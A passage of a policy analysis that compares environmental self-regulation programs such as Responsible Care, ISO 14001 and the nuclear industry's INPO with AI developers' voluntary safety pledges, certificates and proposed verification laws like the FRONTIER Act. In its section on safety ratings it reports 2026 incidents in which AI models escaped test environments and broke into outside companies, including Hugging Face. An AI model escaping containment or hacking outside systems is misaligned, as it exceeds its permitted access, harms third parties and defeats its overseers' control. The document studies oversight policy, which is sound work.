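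Antitrust law makes it difficult for industry associations in the United States to impose stronger penalties. Regulators might object if an association fined its members, and competitors can't agree to boycott a company that stays outside the program. Expulsion is often the harshest penalty available, and a company can avoid it by resigning first.

### Fewer inspections and the threat of regulation

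Less scrutiny from regulators may be another reason for companies to join. Responsible Care members had fewer planned workplace safety inspections, though Li and Khanna found that their overall chance of an inspection was no lower. Planned inspections are more stringent than other kinds, so members still got less scrutiny overall.

Fewer inspections should be most valuable to a plant with hidden problems that have not yet caused an accident or a complaint, so they could attract poor performers. But the study measured how inspectors treated member companies, not why those companies joined. A well-run company might also welcome fewer inspections to save time.

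Government programs often limit this problem by asking more of companies that want larger rewards. Coglianese and Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the programs with the most significant regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members. An agency takes a political risk when it rewards companies it is supposed to regulate, so it combines generous rewards with demanding entry requirements. Coglianese and Nash expect participation to stay low in all but the most inconsequential programs.

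The threat of new rules can also lead an industry to act. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) models how companies can use voluntary restraint to head off political action. Suppose a new regulation would be worth 10 to consumers, but organizing to get it passed would cost them 6. They would gain 4, so they organize. If the industry voluntarily delivers half of the improvement, the regulation would add only 5, which is less than the cost of organizing, so consumers don't organize. The industry avoids regulation by doing half of what the law would have required, and consumers gain 5 instead of 4.

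The heaviest polluters often have the most to lose from new rules, so they might join a program to help prevent them. But new rules would usually cover the whole industry, and each company would prefer that others prevent them. The threat is more likely to affect a company's decision when regulators watch its particular plants. In their 2005 study of ISO 14001, Potoski and Prakash found that a plant with an unusually high number of past inspections had a 2.6% chance of certifying, compared with 1.9% for a plant with unusually few.

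A voluntary program may also mean the threat is weak. Lyon and Maxwell (2000) argue in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* that governments may turn to voluntary agreements when political opposition makes an environmental tax impossible. Companies would then have little to fear from declining to join, and the program would have to attract them with publicity and technical help.

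### Programs as clubs

*Green Clubs* (Potoski and Prakash 2013) combines many of these motives in a theory of voluntary programs as clubs. In economics, a "club good", such as a golf course, is something that many people can use at once but that its owner can keep others from using. A voluntary program's club good is its brand. Members earn the right to use it mostly by meeting the program's obligations, which benefit the public, rather than by paying fees.

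In this theory, a program's rules set what members must do and how the program enforces it. Potoski and Prakash call the enforcement tools (outside audits, public disclosure and penalties) "swords". Tougher standards should make the brand more valuable but leave fewer companies willing to join.

If a program has few members, few people will recognize its brand. Each new member helps to publicize the brand, which makes it more useful to the other members. But if every company belonged, people could no longer use the brand to identify the good ones. Some programs deal with this by offering several levels, such as the certified, silver, gold and platinum ratings that the LEED program awards to buildings.

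The brand also helps a plant only if people understand and reward it. In the 2005 study, plants in well-educated neighborhoods were almost twice as likely to get an ISO 14001 certificate as plants in less educated ones (3.0% compared with 1.6%). Potoski and Prakash suggest that educated neighbors may be better at interpreting the certificate or demand more from a plant.

Responsible Care has a weakness under club theory. If Barnett and King are right, the program protected members and non-members alike against other companies' accidents. An expelled company would have kept that protection, so expulsion would have been a weaker threat than it appeared. ISO 14001 is closer to a true club, because a carmaker can refuse to buy from an uncertified supplier.

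Some members fall short without meaning to. Small companies especially may join because a customer insists, then lack the staff or knowledge to do what they promised. Expelling such a company would keep up the program's average performance but wouldn't make the company any cleaner. Training might do more good, although it would be wasted on a company that joined only to deflect criticism.

### The nuclear industry's safety institute

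The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows how an industry body can enforce high standards without losing its members. American utilities created it after the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident. Barnett and King quote its founding chairman as saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee." One more serious accident could have threatened every nuclear plant in the country.

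INPO has no legal authority over utilities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), but slides published by CSIS, a Washington research institute, describe other ways it can put pressure on them. INPO evaluates plants in detail and can take its concerns to a company's board. Its ratings affect how much insurance a company can get and at what price, and its pressure can lead to a plant shutdown. Some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and the industry responded by giving it more authority.

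INPO's reports are confidential, but insurers and company directors can act on its judgments, so it doesn't depend on the public to tell good plants from bad. King and Lenox concluded from Responsible Care that outsiders must be able to see how members perform, but INPO's example suggests that a few outsiders may be enough if they have power over the company.

INPO also had the backing of a federal regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) endorses some of INPO's programs but kept its legal responsibility for checking that plants follow federal rules, according to an NRC document. A utility that ignored INPO would still have had to satisfy the NRC. After the 2010 BP oil spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling, and its co-chairman said that any new body would supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). James Ellis, a former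 head of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient" in a presentation at CISAC, a security research center at Stanford.

Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), so membership doesn't depend on how well a utility performs. INPO's effect is also hard to measure, because there are no similar American utilities outside it to compare with its members. The country has had no nuclear accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979, but federal regulation and experience with running the plants could explain much of that record.

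The chemical industry would have struggled to copy INPO. INPO had only 26 member companies when Ellis spoke, and all of them ran nuclear power plants. Responsible Care had many more members, which made very different products, and no single regulator backed its codes the way one backed INPO's standards.

Nuclear startups may end INPO's universal membership. Several have balked at joining, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *A Critical Moment For The Nuclear Safety Policeman*. On July 21, 2026, TerraPower announced that INPO had accepted it, making it the first advanced reactor company to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026). If other startups stay out, researchers will for the first time be able to study which kinds of nuclear companies choose to join.

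### When poor performers should join

Whether a program should want poor performers to join depends on its purpose. They have the most pollution to cut and the most to learn, so a regulator who wants less pollution should welcome them, provided that they then improve. But a buyer who uses the program's logo to choose a clean supplier will choose badly if dirty companies can display it, even if those companies are improving.

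The evidence from the main programs for this optimistic view is mixed. The large emitters that joined 33/50 probably improved somewhat because they joined. Responsible Care's dirtier members may have reduced their accidents, but not the emissions of their typical plant.

Members can also respond differently to the same program. According to Nash, Howard and colleagues interviewed 16 mid-sized companies about Responsible Care in 1995. Some said it had little effect beyond documenting what they already did, and others used it mainly for publicity. But some found it useful for improving their practices, and a few called it a "whole new way of thinking." Companies may exaggerate their enthusiasm in an interview, but all 16 had started auditing the safety of the carriers that transported their chemicals.

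Suppose that, in the invented example from the start of this section, meeting the standard cost the dirty company 4 instead of 8. It would then gain 1 by joining and complying (10 − 5 − 4). With strict enforcement, both companies would join and the dirty one would clean up, as a regulator would want. Technical help that lowers the cost of compliance could therefore be as important as the threat of expulsion.

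If a program is meant to attract poor performers and get them to improve, the timing of its strict requirements matters. Performance Track required a clean compliance record at the start, which kept out many of the companies with the most to improve. The chemical distributors' association instead gave members with deficient management systems a year to correct them and made them pay for another audit. Under that approach, a poor performer can join but must eventually improve to keep its membership, as long as the audits measure something that matters.

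## Which AI developers have joined voluntary safety programs, and have they kept their commitments?

Every leading Western AI developer has joined at least one voluntary safety program, and most have joined several. They have kept some of their commitments, although most of the evidence comes from their own publications. The companies that joined most readily also tended to have the best-documented safety practices, but nobody has yet shown that joining made any of them safer.

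### Who has joined what

The table covers eight leading developers as of early December 2026. "Not reported" means only that the company is missing from a published list of certificate holders, which may be incomplete.

| Developer | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | EU code, 2025 | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
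| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | One chapter | Not reported | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, from 2025 | No | Not reported | Yes |

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a trained model. The White House set up no way to monitor compliance. There is also no list of the companies it approached, so xAI may be absent because it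 refused or because nobody asked it to join.

The British and South Korean governments secured the next set of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed at first, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would measure severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not stay below that level.

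Four more companies signed in February 2025: Nvidia, Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI (MLex, 2025). Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had signed in Seoul. But DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which also build leading Chinese models, have signed none of the four pledges in the table.

### The EU code and the law behind it

The EU's voluntary code of practice covers duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes on developers of general-purpose models. They must document their models, respect copyright and, for the most advanced models, manage severe risks. Companies that sign the code can show compliance by following it, which will mean less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Companies that don't sign have the same duties and must show compliance in another way.

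Mexico's Clean Industry program was similar to the EU code, but it temporarily exempted plants from inspections. Companies that sign the EU code can still be investigated and fined.

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the chapter requires each developer to decide who oversees risks, who is responsible for managing them, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance that it is effective. The developer must also give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

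The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. According to its text, the code is guidance that adds no new obligations, as the law firm Paul Weiss points out, but following it could still cost a company more than complying with the Act in another way.

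Enforcement began in August 2026 for new models and starts in 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, as Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) reports. The first companies to face scrutiny were OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories. By October the EU was investigating them over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

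Meta's refusal therefore shows that it preferred another way to comply with regulation that still applies to it. The refusal is weak evidence about how careful the company is.

### Certificates for managing AI

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is roughly the AI equivalent of ISO 14001, the environmental standard. It requires a company to assign responsibility for AI risks, assess them, document its decisions, monitor performance and respond to problems. Private certifiers do the audits.

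CEPA, a policy research center, names Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certificate holders. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft certificates cover only parts of those companies' AI operations. As with ISO 14001, the auditor examines how a company manages risks, so a certificate doesn't guarantee that the company's models are safe from misuse.

Companies get the certificate largely to reassure corporate customers. A developer that sells mostly to consumers has less reason to pay for one, so the lack of a certificate may reflect a company's customer base more than its safety. Carmakers' suppliers showed the same pattern with ISO 14001.

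### The pledges of 2026

On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *AISN #83*, 2026). Each promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess whether they work, and have a board committee review the results. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking other systems. The White House announced no means of enforcement.

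*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised them before. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), the companies have agreed to hire auditors by December 31, which will be an early test, and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

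Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). These companies show no simple preference for weak programs. Meta turned down a code linked to binding law and helped write a pledge with no penalties, as one would expect from a company looking for an easy program, but Microsoft and Amazon accepted the code and did not sign the pledge.

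Microsoft did sign other pledges. In November it signed the Paris Call for AI Safety along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that signatories promised mechanisms for shutting down AI systems, but that the French safety group CeSIA said the pledge lacked enforcement power. Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

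### Grading the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to check whether companies kept their promises. They turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company on every question. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

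The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cutoff, scored 13%.

Companies did best on the commitments they had other reasons to keep. All 16 described what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every kind of risk named in the commitments.

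The companies scored worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 23% in another. Giving Palantir no credit in one calculation and full credit in the other would produce exactly this gap. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies showed no evidence of keeping this commitment.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that made no image or audio models got full marks for labeling AI-generated images and audio.

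### Early and late signatories

Companies that signed earlier scored higher.

| Signed | Companies | Average score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69% | 37% to 83% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 45% | 37% to 53% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13% | |

Nearly everyone got full marks on the four questions about labeling images and audio. Without those questions, the first two groups' averages are even further apart, at 64% and 37%.

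The September group had two fewer months to act, but both groups had at least 15 months. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments, which would be self-selection.

The effect of signing early is hard to separate from other advantages, though. Six of the seven July companies are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, and some are among the richest companies in the world. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group. With only one July company outside the forum, nobody can tell whether signing early, belonging to the forum or having more staff to write safety documents best explains the high scores.

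Some commitments were also a poor fit for the companies that joined later. A company that mostly uses other developers' models has few weights of its own to protect, but it still lost points if it published nothing about protecting them.

### The promise to publish a safety framework

The central promise from Seoul, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and 12 of the 20 signatories had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by the evaluation group METR. The review does not list frameworks from IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI.

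Ten of the 16 original signatories had published a framework, compared with two of the four that signed later. The later group is so small that one more framework from it would have given it the higher rate.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all 12 published frameworks against risk management principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues say low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them.

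Anthropic's scores of 34% here and 80% on the White House commitments are compatible because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues assessed whether a company had shown that it did what it promised, while Stelling and colleagues assessed how much the company promised in its framework. A company can therefore score well in Wang and colleagues' study by keeping modest promises.

Companies have also been slow to keep more specific promises. At a British summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let the government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not provided that access, according to a Politico report cited by Computer Weekly.

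### Did the joiners look safer beforehand?

Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023, so they couldn't test whether the first signatories already had better practices. But their scores describe companies at the end of 2024, before the EU code and the 2026 accord existed, so they give a rough idea of what kinds of companies later joined those programs. The averages below are calculated from the individual scores and exclude xAI, which Wang and colleagues did not rate.

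| Program | Earlier scores of companies that joined | Earlier scores of companies that did not |
|---|---|---|
| EU code, signed in full | 68% (7 companies) | 42% (9 companies) |
| White House accord | 71% (5 companies) | 70% (Microsoft and Amazon) |

The signatories of the EU code scored much higher than the nine other companies, but some of those nine may have had little reason to sign, since not all of them build general-purpose models. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, only Meta declined to sign, and it tied with Amazon for the lowest score of the six. A company picked at random from the six would be one of those two a third of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a link between signing and higher scores.

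For the accord, the comparison covers only companies that attended the White House meeting, and there was practically no difference between those that signed and those that didn't.

There is some evidence that better-documented developers join sooner and join more programs, and no sign of the adverse selection that researchers found in Responsible Care. This finding is much weaker than the one about chemical companies, which was based on pollution reports. The AI scores count documents, so a careless developer that is good at publishing policies will look like a careful one.

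### What safety ratings miss

Wang and colleagues' ratings include some points for membership itself. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to a consortium run by the US government's AI safety institute. Seven got another for belonging to a group that shares information on risks, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. That second point accounts for only about three of the 34 percentage points separating Frontier Model Forum members from other companies.

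It matters much more that the ratings depend on what companies publish. Unlike American chemical plants, AI developers mostly choose what to reveal about their safety practices, so a rating based on public documents can't distinguish a company that does little about safety from one that does more but doesn't disclose it.

The hacking incidents of 2026 show how much such a rating can miss. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) points out that the public knows about these failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. Freedman and Hadfield are arguing for a policy, since they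 support a bill to license outside verifiers, but the companies' control over disclosure does make them hard to compare.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest scores on the White House commitments. The incidents don't show that the ratings had the order backward, because these two companies build some of the most capable models and Anthropic found its incidents by looking for them. A developer that never checked its records would appear to have a cleaner history.

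Published policies also can't show researchers how a company behaves under pressure. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before the Hugging Face incident. According to company emails, executives had pushed for faster testing, which went ahead without adequate security checks.

### Why nobody can estimate a program effect yet

A company can keep a commitment without changing what it does. OpenAI, for example, adopted its safety framework in 2023, so it met the central Seoul commitment before making it. Wang and colleagues recognize this problem and recommend that companies report what they changed because of their commitments.

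Researchers would also have very few non-members to compare with members. All eight developers in the table signed the Seoul commitments, and the leading Chinese developers that did not sign are subject to different laws and serve different markets.

The programs also overlap. A company that improved its testing in 2025 might have been responding to the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments, the EU code, the AI Act or worried customers. Its competitors were responding to most of the same things at the same time.

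An estimate would be more feasible if someone measured the same practices every year at both members and non-members, starting before a program began and using more than public documents. The auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire could gather some of this information, but their reports will go to a committee of each company's board. Outside researchers could use the reports only if the companies published them.

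## What do these findings predict for voluntary certification of frontier AI developers?

The environmental record suggests that the developers with the most to gain from a certificate will opt in, and they may not be the safest. If a scheme offered protection from lawsuits but had weak audits, it would mainly attract developers that feared being sued. If big customers demanded certificates, almost every developer that sold to them would get one. These predictions apply only to opt-in schemes. The main bill in Congress would require the largest developers to hire a verifier but let them choose which one.

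### Two opt-in proposals

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving certified developers legal protection. A government commission would license several private bodies. Each would write its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. Victims could not bring tort claims (lawsuits over harms such as injuries and damaged property) against a certified developer for harm that a user caused by misusing its model. A developer would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body revoked its certificate.

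The shield covers only misuse by users. Ball thinks OpenAI should probably be liable if one of its models escapes a test environment and defrauds people online. The shield would therefore not cover incidents like those of 2026, in which models broke into outside companies during tests.

Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow, promotes a similar model based on independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to check AI developers. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a system in which the government sets safety outcomes, IVOs compete to verify whether AI systems meet them, and companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and legal clarity. The main difference is that Ball would let the private bodies write the standards.

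Ball's proposal draws on an earlier paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, companies could choose and switch private regulators but had to have one. The bill now before Congress is closer to their version.

### The FRONTIER Act would require verification

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* on July 23, 2026, with Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and four other cosponsors. Under the bill, a developer's duties depend on its size.

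| Developer | Threshold | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model, or begun to, with more than 10²⁶ calculations | None, but it must publish a report on each new model |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years | The yearly audit, plus an IVO's assessment at least every six months |

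The bill requires very large developers to retain a licensed IVO, and one that doesn't could be fined up to $1 million a day. The requirement applies only to developers that pass both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a startup that had spent $20 billion on AI but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO. The bill has no liability shield for developers, so a smaller developer would gain no legal protection by hiring an IVO voluntarily.

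The bill is not law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced and had taken no further action as of early September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that cosponsor Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take it up that month. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Even if it passed, the deadline for the largest developers would be a year after the government licensed the first IVO with capacity to take a client.

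The IVO would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property. The IVO would be judging results, but it can't measure disasters that haven't happened, so in practice it would have to rely on tests, documents and its own judgment.

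An unfavorable assessment would not by itself stop a developer from operating. The developer would have 14 days to describe its planned fixes, and the IVO would then give an opinion on whether they were adequate. Later regulations could make some fixes compulsory. The secretary of commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

### Five features compared

The table compares these schemes with the three main environmental programs.

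| Scheme | Entry standard | What the checker examines | Removal | Reward for joining | Can outsiders see performance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care | Join the trade association and accept its codes | Practices | Possible, but rarely or never used | Reputation and lobbying | Emissions, through the TRI |
| 33/50 | Make a pledge | Nobody checks the pledge | None | Public recognition | Emissions, through the TRI |
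| ISO 14001 | Run a management system | Practices | Loss of the certificate | Customers | Emissions, at American plants that report to the TRI |
| Ball's proposal | Meet a private body's standards | Whatever that body's standards cover | Loss of the certificate and the shield | Protection from lawsuits over misuse | Depends on the private body |
| Fathom's IVO model | Meet outcomes set by government | Results | Depends on the law that adopts it | Trusted signal and legal clarity | Depends on the law that adopts it |
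| FRONTIER Act | None, because the largest developers must take part | Practices, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Not for developers, but an IVO can lose its license | None, apart from avoiding fines | Partly, through redacted reports |

Ball's proposal has a stronger penalty than Responsible Care did, because an AI developer that lost its certificate would also lose its legal protection. Chemical companies outside Responsible Care still benefited from the industry's better reputation. But none of the AI schemes would give the public a measure like pounds of benzene, which every plant has to report in the same way.

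### A liability shield would attract developers that fear lawsuits

If a scheme combined a liability shield with weak audits, the developers with the most to lose in court would be the most likely to join. Similarly, Innes and Sam found that a recent enforcement action made a company more likely to join the 33/50 program. Responsible Care's members were also dirtier than other companies in their industries. Neither program offered a formal shield, so confidence in this prediction should be moderate.

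A careful developer can need a liability shield more than a careless one does. Ball points out that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. If a startup built a harmful product on Anthropic's model, Anthropic would be the easiest target even if it had done little wrong. Developers that let anyone download their models are also exposed to lawsuits, because they can't monitor how people use the models. Ball expects courts would in effect hold these developers liable however careful they had been.

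A developer that took reasonable care already has a defense against a negligence claim, and Ball's proposal excludes developers that were grossly negligent. The shield would therefore make the most legal difference to developers that took too little care but were not grossly negligent. Ball would reply that careful developers also need protection, because judges and juries without technical expertise may decide unpredictably what counts as reasonable care.

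A company's wealth could matter more than its carelessness, as in this invented example.

| | Careful, rich developer | Careless, small developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of a misuse disaster | 1% | 4% |
| Damages it would pay | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Expected yearly cost without the shield | $100 million | $20 million |

The small developer would pay only $500 million because that is all it has. If certification cost $30 million a year, the careful developer would gain $70 million by joining and the careless one would lose $10 million. But a rich developer with a 4% chance of disaster would gain $370 million. So among equally rich developers, the less careful would have more reason to join. It is much less certain that members as a whole would be less careful than non-members.

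Weak audits could do more harm after a developer joins. Suppose the careful developer spends $50 million a year on safeguards that keep its chance of disaster at 1% instead of 2%. Without the shield, this saves it $100 million in expected damages. With the shield, the safeguards don't reduce the damages it expects to pay, so it has less reason to keep spending on them unless an auditor insists. This moral hazard could make a scheme harmful even if it attracted careful developers.

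### Certificates that customers demand

If large customers or governments require a certificate, nearly all the developers that want their business will get one, and the certificate will barely help anyone tell which developers are safest. This prediction deserves high confidence. King and colleagues found that carmakers' suppliers were far more likely to get an ISO 14001 certificate, but no more likely to have a working management system. Several leading AI developers already hold the equivalent certificate for managing AI.

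Governments could create this demand without legally requiring developers to certify. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own audit requirements on developers, but states could still set rules for the AI systems they buy. A state could require a certificate from any company that wanted to sell to it. Developers whose users mostly pay nothing or download their models would feel less of this pressure.

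### Audits that check procedures

If auditors only check procedures, certification will probably do more for cheap safety measures than for expensive ones. Responsible Care may have reduced accidents, but not the typical plant's emissions, which cost more to cut. Compulsory outside audits later made no detectable difference to either. Confidence in this prediction is moderate because the evidence on accidents is weak.

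An AI developer can easily confirm that a test environment is cut off from the internet, but delaying a profitable model by three months is expensive. An auditor can easily check that the company has a committee to review releases, though it is harder to tell whether that committee would ever stop one.

The yearly audit in the FRONTIER Act has some of this weakness, because it tests whether a developer follows its own framework. A developer that promised little could pass more easily than one that promised a lot. But the government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, and the IVO would judge whether the largest developers' safeguards were adequate.

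### Strict standards and few members

If certification is demanding and the main reward is a good reputation, few developers will join, and most of those that do will already be well run. This prediction deserves moderate confidence. Performance Track's entry requirements kept out many weaker companies, and the few trade associations known to expel members seem not to have attracted the worst polluters.

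Voluntary certification alone might change little, because the developers that joined would have the least to fix. A liability shield would give weaker developers a reason to join and improve, provided they had to meet the standard to keep it.

### The case that the safest developers would join

Supporters of opt-in verification expect careful developers to want a way to prove it. They may already run most of the tests a certifier would require, so they could qualify more cheaply than their competitors. Fathom reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all moved toward supporting independent verification. Those companies (counting Google DeepMind as Google) also had the three highest scores when Wang and colleagues checked whether developers had kept their White House commitments.

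This is some evidence against adverse selection, but supporting verification is far easier than submitting to an audit. A large developer might support it to influence the rules, or because it expects Congress to require it anyway. The scores also depend on what companies publish. If a certificate is hard to earn and customers notice it, the developers with the best-documented safety practices will probably join first, but it is much less certain that these are the safest developers.

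### Developers would choose their own referees

Critics worry that developers would hire whichever verifier was easiest to satisfy. If the government rarely punished lenient verifiers, developers with problems to hide would have the most reason to choose them. This prediction deserves only low to moderate confidence. ISO 14001 auditors depend on fees from the plants they audit, but the studies of that program did not measure whether poor performers chose more lenient auditors.

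Ball's answer is to penalize every company that uses a bad verifier. Suppose companies A and B both choose a lenient verifier, and B's model then causes major harm. The government could revoke the verifier's license, which would end A's legal protection as well as B's. That risk should make A prefer a verifier that is strict with all its clients.

The threat of revoking a verifier's license may be less convincing when there are only a few developers. If one verifier covered three of the largest, revoking its license would remove protection from all three, including any that had done nothing wrong, so officials might hesitate to do it. Company A also can't easily learn how strictly the verifier treats Company B. In Ball's example, the punishment comes only after the harm.

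The FRONTIER Act would keep some of the same conflict, because developers would hire their own IVOs and never have to switch. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit, but it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for IVOs to the Commerce Department. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight will begin too late unless verification is truly independent and records are made as events happen.

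The bill has some protections against lenient IVOs. An IVO must send each report to the government at the same time as to the developer, so the developer can't suppress a bad one. The government can also order another assessment to check the first. If a model that an IVO verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the IVO loses its license unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives IVOs a reason to report problems, perhaps even minor ones. But the bill also makes IVOs immune from almost all lawsuits over a disaster, so the license is the main thing they have to lose.

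Fathom (2026) welcomed the bill, although its own model lets companies opt in. Compulsory verification would prevent adverse selection among the largest developers, because none could decline. The worst of them could still end up with the most lenient IVOs.

### How far the comparison with chemical companies holds

The environmental studies are a better guide to why companies join than to how often AI developers will join or how much certification would help. King and Lenox had data on about 1,500 chemical companies, while one cosponsor described the FRONTIER Act as covering only a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

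With so few companies, chance can easily look like adverse selection. Suppose four of eight developers join a scheme. Even if safety didn't affect their decisions, there would be a 24% chance that at least three of the four were from the less safe half. One chief executive's opinion of the scheme could also change the result.

An industry with few companies also has advantages. Each company knows that a disaster at another could bring harsh regulation on all of them, which helped the nuclear industry's safety institute get every utility to join. A government can track eight companies much more easily than 1,500, so it has less need to rely on volunteers.

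Who stays out of a voluntary scheme for AI developers could matter more than how much the members improve, because the chance of a catastrophe may depend mostly on the least careful developer. Suppose seven developers each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and an eighth has a 5% chance. If the first seven joined and each cut their risk to 0.1%, the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from about 11% to 6%, and nearly all the remaining risk would come from the eighth. Pollution adds up across companies, so a chemical program that persuaded seven of eight equally polluting companies to cut their emissions by 90% would reduce the total by almost 80%.

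Catastrophes are also too rare to show whether a scheme works. If four careful developers each had a 1% yearly chance of causing one and four careless developers each had a 2% chance, there would be a 30% chance that none of the eight caused a catastrophe in ten years. In that case, nobody could use their records to tell the careful developers from the careless ones. Researchers had 304 serious accidents from the early years of Responsible Care to study and still couldn't agree on how many accidents the program had prevented.

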